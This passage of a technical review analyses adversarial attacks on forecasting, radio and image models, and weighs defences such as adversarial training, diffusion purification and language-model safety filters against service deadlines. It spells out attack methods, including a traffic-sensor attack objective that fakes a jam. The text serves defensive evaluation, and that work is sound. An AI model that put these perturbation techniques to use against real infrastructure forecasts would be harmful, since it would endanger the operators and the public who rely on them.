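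Each cell in the table lists results for three of the datasets in this order: electricity use, road traffic in Seattle, and weather in Jena, Germany. The clean error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the actual values. The other columns show how many times larger the error became, averaged over all the budgets. SimBA tries one change to the input at a time and keeps those that increase the error. It needs only the model's outputs, whereas PGD uses the model's gradients.

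| Model | Clean error | Error under PGD (multiple of clean) | Error under SimBA (multiple of clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 27% / 7% / 5% | 28.25 / 28.45 / 39.32 | 2.45 / 1.96 / 3.19 |
| TimeMoE | 28% / 6% / 6% | 1.19 / 1.25 / 1.04 | 1.37 / 1.39 / 1.41 |
| UniTS | 28% / 7% / 5% | 1.18 / 1.34 / 1.40 | 1.00 / 1.01 / 1.04 |
| Moirai | 27% / 7% / 21% | 1.31 / 2.61 / 1.64 | 1.06 / 1.44 / 1.13 |
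| Chronos | 28% / 8% / 5% | not tested | 1.05 / 1.15 / 1.19 |
| TabPFN-TS | 34% / 10% / 8% | not tested | 1.53 / 1.84 / 2.25 |

TimesFM is among the most accurate models on clean data but by far the most fragile under PGD, so clean accuracy does not indicate robustness. Its largest errors may not be the most dangerous, however. If the error of an electricity forecast rises to 28 times the usual 27%, the forecast is off by more than seven times the actual consumption, and a simple range check would reject it.

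A moderate error in a direction the attacker chose is harder to notice. In targeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues tried to halve, double or flip a forecast, or to make it drift steadily away. Against TimesFM, PGD closed 58% to 80% of the gap between the original forecast and the attacker's target. PGD often failed against UniTS, where an attempt to halve the forecast left it further from the target than before.

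SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD on all three datasets, although it has far less information about the model. An attacker with full access could also run SimBA, so the PGD figures overstate TimeMoE's robustness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TimeMoE's gating mechanism, which sends each input to a few of its sub-networks, disrupts the gradients that PGD uses. Chronos and TabPFN-TS round readings into bins, which also blocks ordinary gradients. An attacker could try approximate gradients instead, as evaluators of image purifiers do.

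A longer window made forecasts more accurate on clean data but easier to attack. When the attacker could alter half the readings, lengthening the window from 128 to 512 readings raised the error under PGD attack more than sevenfold. The reason may be the same as in the linear forecaster, where every extra reading with a nonzero weight gives the attacker another term to change.

The first version of the study, from May 2025, tested no defence. In the December revision, Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning, which continues an existing model's training on perturbed inputs, takes little compute and makes the models substantially more robust. It helped even when the fine-tuning data came from a different field. If later work confirms this, the supplier of a foundation model could fine-tune it once for all its customers, without collecting data from each.

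Language models can also forecast if they receive the readings as text. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that attacks that don't use gradients can reduce the accuracy of several such models far more than random noise does.

In *Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Foundation Models*, Achar (2026) repaired a newer version of TimesFM without retraining it. The method finds the layer where a perturbation begins to corrupt the forecast, then makes one small correction to that layer's weights. On four electricity series, the squared error under PGD fell by a factor of 96 to 860. The correction is designed to restore the forecast for an attack that has already taken place, so an attacker who searches for a new perturbation against the corrected model is a harder test.

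### Adversarial training for electricity, weather and traffic

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, trained a forecaster to predict one customer's electricity use over the next 12 hours from the previous 84. On clean data, its average error was 6.53% of the actual value. The attacker can make any change to the readings that does not set off an alarm, which compares each incoming reading with the forecaster's prediction for that hour. This is more realistic for a meter than a fixed limit on the size of the changes, because nobody inspects meter readings the way they would a photograph.

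The researchers trained the forecaster on clean data, ran PGD against it until the alarm was about to sound, and fine-tuned it on the altered readings with the true future values as targets. This reduced the error under attack by up to 10% across their benchmark datasets, which is a small gain. If an attack doubled an error of 6.5% to 13%, a 10% reduction would lower it only to 11.7%.

The attack used in training may have been too weak. Anand and Pappas also built attacks that need no access to the forecaster and compute no gradients, because small changes to the input have a nearly linear effect on the output. These attacks caused at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size. A forecaster trained only on the weaker perturbations may not resist the stronger ones.

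They also derive limits on the damage, and these limits grow when the forecaster's internal dynamics are unstable. For example, suppose a forecaster feeds each prediction back in as the next input. If every step multiplies the previous value by 1.1, an error of 2 in the latest reading grows to 6.3 after 12 steps, whereas multiplying by 0.9 shrinks it to about 0.6. A developer can therefore gain some robustness from the model's design, before any adversarial training.

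Electricity forecasts also depend on weather data, which often comes from public sources outside the operator's control. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) treats this data as the most likely target and shows how false data could disrupt power restoration after a blackout. Training a load forecaster against perturbed meter readings would not necessarily protect it from false temperature data.

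AI weather forecasts may themselves be vulnerable to attack. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) steered an AI weather model towards outcomes of their choice by making small changes to its starting conditions. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) attacks models such as GenCast, a diffusion model that generates each future state of the atmosphere from the previous ones. According to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), changes equivalent to tampering with a single satellite can misdirect a forecast, and ordinary measurement error can hide these changes. No weather model yet has a mathematical guarantee of robustness. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* argues for delaying large-scale use until the data sources can be fully trusted.

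Simple data checks would catch some successful perturbations. In the attacks on electricity-price forecasts in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026), some altered inputs had physically impossible negative values, and the larger changes were easy for a person to spot. An operator should run such checks before adopting adversarial training, because they take almost no effort and rule out the crudest attacks.

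Traffic forecasting has the most developed research on adversarial training. The models take speeds or vehicle counts from sensors across a road network and predict the next few values at every sensor. Earlier studies let the attacker slightly alter the readings of many sensors, and reported that adversarial training restored robustness. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, Zhang (2026) objects that a real attacker would control a few sensors and care about one route. For example, the attacker might want navigation software to send drivers elsewhere.

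Network-wide averages hide that kind of attack. In a network of 200 sensors with an average forecast error of 3 miles an hour, raising the error at four sensors to 15 increases the average only to 3.24, although forecasts for the chosen route are now useless.

Zhang's attack imitates a traffic jam. It looks for changes δ to the readings X that minimise

Σ_target ℓ( f(X + δ), y_jam ) + λ_1 · ‖δ‖_1 + λ_2 · R_space + λ_3 · R_time,

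where y_jam is the low speed that the attacker wants the model f to predict and ℓ measures the distance from it. The second term keeps the changes few. R_space penalises readings that disagree with nearby sensors, and R_time penalises jerky changes. For three successive speeds a, b and c, the time penalty is |c − 2b + a|. A steady slowdown from 60 to 50 to 40 has a penalty of zero, while a sudden drop from 60 and 60 to 30 has a penalty of 30. The attack has no limit on how far a reading may move, provided that the sensor could plausibly have reported it.

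This attack multiplied the error on the targeted roads several times over but barely changed the network-wide average. Adversarial training against ordinary budget-limited perturbations hardly reduced the damage. Image classifiers have a similar problem with types of perturbation they were not trained on, but here the developer cannot solve it just by adding the missing type to the training data. Training against the imitation jams worked better but made the forecaster less accurate. A well-made false jam and a real one can look the same and call for different forecasts, so a model that learns to discount false jams also learns to discount real ones.

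Adversarial training does not help much with ordinary faults. In *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2025), it made a traffic model slightly more robust to random noise but brought no clear benefit when data was missing. Sensors fail far more often than they are attacked, but an operator can't count on better everyday reliability to justify the extra computation.

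### A language model that predicts antenna ports

A fluid antenna can receive a radio signal at any of several positions, or ports. Conditions at each port change as the user moves, so a phone benefits from predicting which port will be best next. *Trustworthy GenAI over 6G* (Son, Chien and Kim, 2025) studies Port-LLM, a language model adapted to this task. Port-LLM forecasts by choosing from a list, as a classifier does.

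Port-LLM reached about 95% accuracy once training had converged. The attacker used gradients to perturb the radio channel measurements and refined the perturbations over five periods. The attack had little effect in the first period because the model was still learning and the attack had not yet adapted to it. Accuracy fell clearly and steadily from the second period onwards. Son and colleagues plot the decline but do not give a figure for it.

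Their defence goes well beyond ordinary adversarial training. One component proposes defensive settings, a second tests them against simulated attacks, and a third gradually introduces the best ones, returning to an earlier version if performance drops too far. The defence aims to keep accuracy above a minimum level under any attack rather than to stop every attack. The defended model took longer to train but stayed stable under attack.

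The case study supports the modest claim that a model can keep working if its defences adapt while the attacker does. It does not test plain adversarial training on the same task, so it is unclear whether the scheme's extra components are necessary. Son and colleagues also warn that the scheme may add delay in use and could exceed the computing capacity of small edge devices.

### Purifying radio signals and sensor readings

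*Robust Wireless Receivers Against Over-The-Air Attacks via Diffusion-driven Adaptation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion purification to protect a neural network that decodes radio signals from an attacker who transmits interference. A diffusion model trained on normal signals shifts each received signal towards a more probable one, and the receiver combines several decodings. Compared with other methods, this reduced the share of wrongly decoded bits about tenfold across a range of attacks.

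A radio receiver is a favourable case for purification because the transmitter sends signals from a known, limited set, so the purifier can safely move an unusual signal towards the nearest normal one. Electricity demand and road traffic have no such set. A forecaster also has to estimate something that has not happened yet, whereas a receiver has to recover what the transmitter has already sent.

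On sensor data from a steel plant, purification raised a classifier's robust accuracy from 61.0% to 81.5%. This is also somewhat encouraging for forecasting, but a forecaster would carry any change in the exact readings into its output. With the first set of weights in the linear example, a purifier that lowers the latest reading by 4 lowers the forecast by 2.

Very little direct evidence exists on purifying the inputs of forecasting models. Zhang reviewed defences for traffic forecasting and found purification only in other fields, such as vision, and Achar describes defences designed for time series as scarce. The case for purification in forecasting therefore rests mainly on analogy with images and radio, and on what is known about how denoisers behave.

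The closest method researchers have considered for traffic replaces a suspicious reading with an estimate from neighbouring sensors. Zhang rejects this because it discards the original reading and fails if the attacker has also altered the neighbours. His alternative, VetTraffic, keeps every reading and gives each sensor a suspicion score. A detector computes the score by comparing the sensor with those upstream and downstream and with its own recent past. A small additional network then uses the score to adjust the input to a fixed, adversarially trained forecaster.

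The test was demanding because the attacker knew about the detector and could compute exact gradients through it. VetTraffic still had lower errors than the forecaster trained against false jams in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. Its lead was widest on an attack that neither was trained on, and it lost almost no accuracy on clean data. This is good evidence for combining detection with adversarial training. It also suggests that a forecaster can benefit from information about a suspicious reading while still using the reading.

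### Real spikes that look like attacks

A purifier moves unusual data, including genuine rare events, towards typical values. To see when this becomes a problem, suppose hourly demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, but in one hour in 1,000 a real surge raises the mean to 150. The purifier adds noise with standard deviation σ, then replaces the noisy reading with the average of the clean values that could have produced it, weighted by how probable each one is given that reading.

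A genuine surge reading of 150 arrives, and the random noise on it happens to be zero. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the noisy reading came from a surge are

(1/999) · exp( 50² / [2(25 + σ²)] ).

With σ = 10, the odds are about 22 to 1 in favour of a surge, and the purifier outputs 148. Doubling the noise to σ = 20 makes the odds about 53 to 1 against, and the purifier erases the surge, outputting 104. Even with σ = 10, about one run in six draws noise of −10 or less, and the purifier then outputs 120 or lower.

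The lower setting works well against small attacks. If an attacker raises an ordinary reading from 100 to 110 and the noise is again zero, the purifier brings it back to 102. But if the attacker raises it to 150, the purifier treats it as it would a real surge, so no choice of σ can preserve real surges and remove identical false ones.

Real purifiers would process many readings at once, which should help. A surge that lasts several hours during a heatwave fits a familiar pattern, so a denoiser trained on both demand and temperature should tend to keep it. An attacker faking such a surge would have to falsify the temperature too. The real events most at risk of being removed are short, isolated and absent from the training data, such as the first minutes of an equipment failure.

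Simpler filters have the same weakness. A median filter replaces each reading with the median of that reading and its two neighbours, so in the sequence 51, 90, 53 it changes the 90 to 53, whether or not the spike was real. If demand stays high for a second hour, the filter keeps the rise. The filter also can't process the newest reading until the next one arrives, which with hourly data means waiting an hour, far longer than any of the image purifiers take to run.

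An alarm does not alter the readings, but someone still has to choose its sensitivity. Anand and Pappas set the threshold by the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept. Lowering the threshold catches smaller attacks but causes more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an alarm on an hourly meter would give about 88 false alarms a year. Many would probably come from real spikes, since the forecasting model predicts those worst.

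Average accuracy on clean data is a poor measure of how a defence handles real and false surges. If real surges make up 0.1% of hours and a defence makes the forecast error in those hours ten times as large, the overall average error rises by only about 0.9%. An evaluator would have to run recorded surges through the defence and report their errors separately, alongside the errors for false surges of the same size and shape.

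## Whether the defences fit services with deadlines and reliability targets

Many researchers say that diffusion purification is too slow for live use. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) calls it impractical for real-time defence. RISE, the Swedish research institute where DiffCAP was developed, attributes this to a long, fixed purification time. *Generative AI for Vulnerability Detection in 6G Wireless Networks* (2025) makes the same objection to large transformers and diffusion models in general when they run on limited equipment. In *Generative Diffusion Models for Mobile Edge IoT Security*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues also cite memory and energy use.

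Spelled out, the argument against using a defence in such a service has four premises:

1. The service must answer within a deadline for a stated share of requests.
2. The defence adds work.
3. Nobody can cut that work enough without losing robustness.
4. Nobody can move the work elsewhere, such as to a time before the request arrives.

The argument fails if any one premise is false, and the weak premise is not the same for adversarial training as for purification.

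### Deadlines in numbers

The strictest published deadlines are for radio links. ETSI (2025), the European telecommunications standards body, gives the targets for the most demanding class of 5G traffic. A 32-byte packet must cross the radio link within 1 millisecond with a probability of 99.999%, and average latency should be 0.5 milliseconds each way. A 300-byte message between vehicles must arrive within 3 to 10 milliseconds with the same reliability.

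These limits cover only the radio link, so they would apply to a purifier inside a neural radio receiver. The time taken by a purifier on a distant server would instead count towards the delay allowed for the whole service. According to 3GPP's *Performance requirements*, that delay includes the radio link, transmission through the network and on to the server, and data processing. Naeem, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on GenAI-Driven Digital Twins*, expect 6G to bring the end-to-end delay below 1 millisecond, which would leave almost no time for a defence.

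The software that manages a radio network has more time. ETSI's 2026 specification for open radio networks describes three kinds of control loop. The slowest typically take 1 second or more, "near-real-time" loops take on the order of 10 milliseconds or more, and the loops that schedule radio transmissions can take less than 10 milliseconds.

*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving benchmark that sends a set of camera images to a car's computer 12 or 15 times a second. The computer should finish each set before the next arrives, so it has 83 or 67 milliseconds. The benchmark reports the response time that only one query in 1,000 exceeds. For telephone speech, the International Telecommunication Union advises keeping one-way delay below 150 milliseconds in its recommendation G.114 (2003).

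Chat services can take longer. MLCommons (2026), the consortium that runs the MLPerf benchmarks, requires large language models to produce the first token within 1.5 to 3 seconds for 99% of requests, depending on the model and test. The limit for each later token is 15 or 80 milliseconds. NVIDIA lists a stricter test for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which must produce the first token within 0.5 seconds and then 33 tokens a second.

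The table compares these limits with the 0.2 seconds that DBLP, the one-step purifier from Huang and colleagues, needs for one picture.

| Task | Time allowed | Share of cases | Part of the time that 0.2 s would use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-byte packet over a radio link | 1 ms | 99.999% | 200 times the limit |
| Message between vehicles | 3–10 ms | 99.999% | 20 to 67 times the limit |
| Near-real-time network control | From about 10 ms | None stated | Up to 20 times the limit |
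| Camera images, 15 a second | 67 ms | 99.9% | 3 times the limit |
| Telephone speech, one way | 150 ms | None stated | 1.3 times the limit |
| First token, small chat model | 0.5 s | 99% | 40% |
| First token, large chat model | 1.5–3 s | 99% | 7% to 13% |

Whether 0.2 seconds counts as real-time therefore depends on the service. It might suit a chatbot that accepts photographs, but it is 200 times the limit for the strictest radio link. A purifier for a short list of radio measurements could be much smaller than an image purifier, but it would still have to be hundreds of times as fast.

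Forecasting often has the loosest deadline. An hourly electricity forecast can take several seconds. Even the original DiffPure, which takes 17 seconds to purify an ImageNet picture, would use less than 0.5% of the hour. Purification is therefore fast enough for hourly forecasts, though it may remove a real surge from the readings.

Adversarial training would add nothing in the last column for any of these tasks, provided that the developer keeps the same network.

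### How extra work lengthens the queue

In its tests of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, MLCommons sends requests at random moments, as users do. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, and service times also vary randomly (following an exponential distribution) around a mean of S seconds, then the mean response time on one server is

T = S / (1 − λS).

Suppose 10 requests arrive per second and each takes 50 milliseconds on average. The server is busy half the time, and the mean response time is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 seconds. A purifier that adds 40 milliseconds raises the mean service time to 90 milliseconds. The server is then busy 90% of the time, and the mean response time rises by 0.8 seconds, to 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9 seconds.

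The slowest responses matter more for a deadline. In this model, the share of requests that take longer than d seconds is e^(−d/T). With a deadline of 1 second, about one request in 22,000 is late without the purifier and one in three is late with it. The slowest 1% of requests take more than 0.46 seconds without the purifier and more than 4.1 seconds with it.

Most of this delay comes from a lack of capacity, which the operator can fix by buying more servers. Adding a second server to the same queue cuts the mean response time with the purifier to about 113 milliseconds, not far above the 90 milliseconds of work that each request needs. An operator should therefore check first whether the purifier meets the deadline on an idle machine, and then how many machines are needed to keep the queue short.

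Adversarial training does not change the queue of requests if the model stays the same size. But some of the most robust classifiers use large networks, so an operator whose deadline allows only a small one may have to accept less robustness.

### Inputs that take longer to clean

Some purifiers take longer on some inputs than on others. DiffCAP keeps adding noise until the image encoder's output stabilises, and UDAP stops after one round for most clean photographs but may need up to 100 for perturbed ones. This shortens the average time on ordinary traffic, but it lets an attacker slow the service down by sending inputs that are hard to purify.

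A few such inputs are enough. Take a server that receives 10 requests a second and needs 30 milliseconds for each. The mean wait in the queue is

λ · E[S²] / [2(1 − ρ)],

where ρ is the fraction of time the server is busy and E[S²] the average of the squared service time. This gives about 6 milliseconds. Now suppose an attacker sends one request in 20, and each of those takes a full second to purify. The server is busy 79% of the time instead of 30%, and the mean wait rises to about 1.2 seconds for everyone. The attacker needs to send only one picture every two seconds and doesn't have to fool the model at all.

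With a 100-millisecond limit on purification, the mean wait in this example drops to about 10 milliseconds. The service then needs a rule for handling pictures that are only partly clean.

DiffPure runs the same number of steps on every input, so an attacker cannot make one picture take longer to purify than another of the same size. This is one advantage of the fixed purification time that RISE presents as a weakness of older methods. The protected model's running time may still vary. Shojaei and colleagues note that object detectors propose more boxes in crowded scenes, so later processing takes longer. A test on simple scenes would not show this extra time.

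### Cutting the work

The one-step purifiers OSCP and DBLP are far faster than DiffPure and were at least as robust in the same tests, but those tests used weak attacks. NADD, from Nguyen and colleagues, was tested against stronger attacks and takes 1.08 seconds on an H100. That is 36% to 72% of the time allowed for the first token from a large chat model, and it exceeds every stricter limit in the table.

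Cars and drones have smaller processors. Khalili and colleagues report a latency of 200 milliseconds for LightPure on their Jetson board, which they describe as real-time. At the driving test's rate of 15 images per second, three new images would arrive in that time. LightPure has about 45.6 million parameters, more than 50 times as many as the CIFAR-10 classifier it protects, which has 0.86 million.

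Those timings are for pictures of at most 64 by 64 pixels. Two of the three driving tasks that Shojaei and colleagues describe use images of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, about 32 times the area of a 512 by 512 picture. OSCP takes 0.1 seconds per 512 by 512 picture, so at that rate one processor would need more than three seconds per driving image. Purification would have to be about 50 times as fast to finish before the next image arrived, and even that would leave no time for the detector. The third task uses six smaller camera images per query, 12 times a second, so a purifier would have to clean 72 images a second.

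Published timings are also usually averages. Khalili and colleagues, for example, report the average time over 1,000 images classified one at a time. An average can't show whether the system meets a time limit for 99.9% of queries, and only one query in a sample of 1,000 lies beyond that point. Shojaei and colleagues chose the 99.9% level partly because each extra decimal place requires more samples. Their full benchmark already takes about a day to run.

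Purifying text by paraphrase is slow because a second language model has to rewrite the whole prompt. At 15 milliseconds per token, rewriting a 100-token prompt takes 1.5 seconds, the entire time allowed for the first token in the strictest MLCommons test. Inputs in the same suite's article-summarising task average 5,000 tokens, and rewriting one of that length would take 75 seconds. Speculative decoding or a smaller paraphraser would help, but long documents will remain a problem for any defence that rewrites them word by word.

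### Retraining when data or attacks change

Adversarial training largely avoids delaying responses because users don't wait for the extra training. But *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* criticises it for transferring poorly to unseen attacks. A service therefore stays exposed to a new attack until a retrained model replaces the old one.

Training is often the shortest part of that delay. The SecPO language model and the robust image classifiers of Huang, Chen and Lin each take less than two days to train on 8 to 16 processors. Collecting examples of the attack, testing the new model and releasing it can take much longer. Suppose 100 requests a day use a new attack and half of them succeed. If a retrained model takes two weeks to reach users, the attack will have succeeded 700 times by then.

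Cars are the hardest case. Shojaei and colleagues note that new models can't go into vehicles straight away, because vehicles take a long time to develop and engineers must verify each new model's safety. Passenger vehicles then last 9 to 23 years. A car that relies on adversarial training alone may therefore face attacks much newer than its model.

Some operators cannot retrain their classifiers at all. Khalili and colleagues note that the classifiers in autonomous machines are often proprietary, so the company that builds the machine may have no access to their parameters. A purifier doesn't require that access, but LightPure must be trained separately for each dataset and tested at several noise levels to find the best one. A purifier that runs quickly may therefore still cause a delay when it has to be retrained for a new dataset.

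*Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (2026) recommends adversarial training for models in 6G networks, even though it requires retraining. The paper warns that manipulated inputs to these models could cause wrong resource allocation or even large-scale disruption.

### Purifying only suspicious inputs

Nearly all requests to most services are harmless, so a service could run a quick detector on every input and purify only those that look suspicious. Suppose the detector takes 2 milliseconds and wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary inputs, and the purifier takes 200 milliseconds. The average time added to an ordinary input is then 2 + 0.005 × 200 = 3 milliseconds, compared with 200 milliseconds if the service purified every input.

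The slowest requests don't improve nearly as much. One ordinary request in 200 still waits the full 200 milliseconds. If that wait exceeds the deadline, the service can meet a target of 99% but not one of 99.9%. Selective purification suits a strict target only if the detector's false-alarm rate is below the share of requests that may be late.

The detector also limits the protection. If it catches 90% of attacked inputs and the purifier corrects 60% of those, only 54% of attacked inputs get the right answer, plus any that the model gets right by itself. An adaptive attacker would optimise against the detector too. Another attacker could trigger the detector on purpose, so that the purifier has to process large numbers of harmless pictures.

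An adversarially trained model behind the detector would give some protection against adversarial inputs that the detector misses. Khalili and colleagues tested a robust classifier with LightPure purifying every input. The combination was slightly more robust than either defence alone, but clean accuracy fell slightly. Purifying fewer inputs should reduce that loss, although they did not test this.

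Abasi, Aloqaily and Guizani (2026), in *Enhancing Beamforming Security in 6G Networks*, use one language model both to check radio measurements for signs of tampering and to correct them before a second model chooses where to aim the signal. They call the approach lightweight because the second model needs no retraining, but that does not mean it runs quickly. ETSI lists beamforming among the tasks of the lower-level control loops, which can run in less than 10 milliseconds, while even the strictest MLCommons limits for large language models allow 15 milliseconds for a single token. A small language model that outputs corrected numbers directly might be quick enough, but only a measurement on the network's own hardware could show whether it is.

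### Running the purifier in parallel

Extra processors can reduce the delay. A service that votes over nine purified copies can purify all nine at once, in roughly the time of one, but it has to wait for the slowest. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of running late, at least one of the nine will be late 8.6% of the time. The service can avoid most of these delays by answering as soon as five copies agree.

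Several purifiers can process video frames in turn. Three that each take 200 milliseconds per frame can together keep up with 15 frames a second, but every result still arrives 200 milliseconds late. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 5.6 metres in that time. The delay might be acceptable for reading speed-limit signs, but not for emergency braking.

With live speech, the service must also wait for the speaker, and faster hardware can't shorten that wait. The speech purifier of Bai and colleagues takes about 1.4% of a recording's duration to run, or 14 milliseconds for one second of sound, but if it works on one-second pieces, the service must first wait a full second for each piece. Shorter pieces would reduce the wait but give the purifier less context, and the robustness figures for whole recordings might not hold for them.

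The protected model can also start on the original input while the purifier runs. The service uses this provisional answer only if it can undo the result, then replaces it with the answer for the purified input. A shop could update its product recommendations this way, but a payment or a turn of the steering wheel is harder to undo. The model also has to run twice for every request.

### When the purifier runs out of time

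Every service with a deadline needs a rule for late answers. Suppose the purifier finishes in time for 99.5% of requests. If the service rejects the rest, it cannot reach a 99.9% reliability target. If it sends them to the model unpurified, it meets the deadline, but anyone who can make purification run long can bypass the defence.

A better rule is to send late inputs to a fallback that is quick and reasonably safe. A classifier could use an adversarially trained model, perhaps one that is less accurate on clean inputs. A forecasting service could use the value for the same hour on the previous day, as long as it stored that value before the attack. A robot can slow down or stop, although stopping is not always safe. The fallback has to be good enough that an attacker gains little by triggering it.

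Son and colleagues include a fallback in their defence for antenna-port prediction. When an attack does not match anything the system has prepared for, a coordinating program switches to defences that have already proved stable and keeps using them while the system gradually learns about the attack. This may reduce performance somewhat, but it is meant to keep the service running.

An operator could also separate fast decisions from slow ones. ETSI requires the slow control loops in a radio network to take much longer than the fast ones for the same task, because the system could otherwise become unstable. The slow loop has a second or more to act, so the operator could purify its input data and let it set limits on what the fast loop may do. The fast loop would run an adversarially trained model without a purifier. An attacker who fooled that model could do damage only within those limits.

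### Filters that run beside a language model

The delay that a separate defence adds to a live service depends on whether the main model has to wait for it. A filter on a language model decides whether to block a request or an answer but does not rewrite it, so the main model can start at once while the service holds back the answer until the filter has finished. The user waits for whichever takes longer. A purifier changes the model's input, so it has to finish before the model can start, and the user waits for the sum of the two times.

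Anthropic has published overheads for two generations of such filters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one classifier to check requests and another to check the answer token by token as the model writes it. Together they added 23.7% to the computation needed to serve the model and raised refusals of live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, screened every exchange with a classifier that needs little computation and sent only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. This took one fortieth of the computation of running their baseline classifier on every exchange, and the filters refused 0.05% of live traffic.

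These overheads are small next to those of purification, which Khalili and colleagues found made classification take from four to more than 50 times as long. Even if the first-generation filters ran in sequence with the main model on the same server, they would raise the processing time in the queueing example from 50 to about 62 milliseconds and the mean response time from 100 to 162 milliseconds. The comparison slightly favours the filters, because they guard a very large model and almost any addition would be small relative to it. They also only have to recognise forbidden content. A filter can't restore a perturbed photograph, so a user whose picture someone else has tampered with would get a refusal instead of an answer.

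The second generation also supports the case for selective purification, because it also runs a quick check followed by a slower one and works on real traffic with few false alarms. Nobody has reported comparable results for a detector followed by a diffusion purifier.

### Reliability apart from speed

A defence that meets every deadline can still miss a reliability target of 99.9%, which allows one request in 1,000 to fail. If a wrong refusal counts as a failure, Anthropic's first filters, which added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, would use nearly four times that allowance. The second generation, at 0.05%, would use half of it.

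Image classifiers fall short of 99.9% accuracy even without a defence, so a defended classifier is better judged by how much of the undefended model's accuracy it keeps. In the driving benchmark, Shojaei and colleagues require two of the three models to keep 99.9% of their reference accuracy and the third to keep 99%. The rule limits how much accuracy engineers may lose when they store numbers less precisely to gain speed. It shows how little loss they consider acceptable, although it was not written for security defences. With OSCP, an ImageNet classifier keeps only 96.3% of its accuracy.

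The loss of performance on clean inputs depends on the task. Khalili and colleagues report that LightPure lowers clean accuracy by about 4% on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on German traffic signs. Signs have bold shapes and few colours, which probably makes them easier to recognise after purification than photographs of animals. The effect of adversarial training also varies. It badly damaged some of the language models that Fu and Wang tested, but SecPO left usefulness unchanged.

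Random purifiers can also give different answers to the same input. If a car misreads a sign in 1% of purified frames, independently each time, it has a 26% chance of at least one misreading in 30 frames, or two seconds of video. A majority vote over those frames would almost never be wrong, so randomness does little harm in video. It does more harm in a service that decides once, such as an identity check, where an honest customer may fail for no visible reason. To reproduce the failure, engineers would need a record of the random numbers as well as the image.

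A purifier is also one more component that can fail. If the model and the purifier are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both work only 99.8% of the time. That means about 86 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month instead of 43. To keep the original target, each would have to reach 99.95%. The operator could bypass a broken purifier, but the model would then run without protection. Adversarial training adds no component to the live service. Its main risk is that a faulty retrained model can affect every request once released, so operators should keep the old version ready.

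### Evidence from live services

Adversarial training has the best record in practice. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, which has a very large number of users, on attacks from GPT-Red, and a deadline did not prevent this.

The published timings for diffusion purifiers come from laboratories. Khalili and colleagues call their system a proof of concept. They leave out sensor and network delays, and generated the attacks in advance on a larger computer. Son and colleagues say that most evaluations of attacks and defences for AI in 6G are still simulations, and call for large public testbeds.

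An operator can fill much of this gap without risk to users by sending copies of live requests through a purifier and not returning the resulting answers to users. The operator could compare these answers with the ones users received to see how often purification changes the result, and could record the slowest purification times under real load. To be 95% confident that fewer than one request in 1,000 goes wrong, the operator needs about 3,000 requests in a row without a failure. For the 99.999% reliability target of the strictest radio links, the number is about 300,000. That many requests would keep one H100 busy for about two weeks at DiffPure's 4.13 seconds per picture, while DBLP, at 0.2 seconds, would need about 17 hours.
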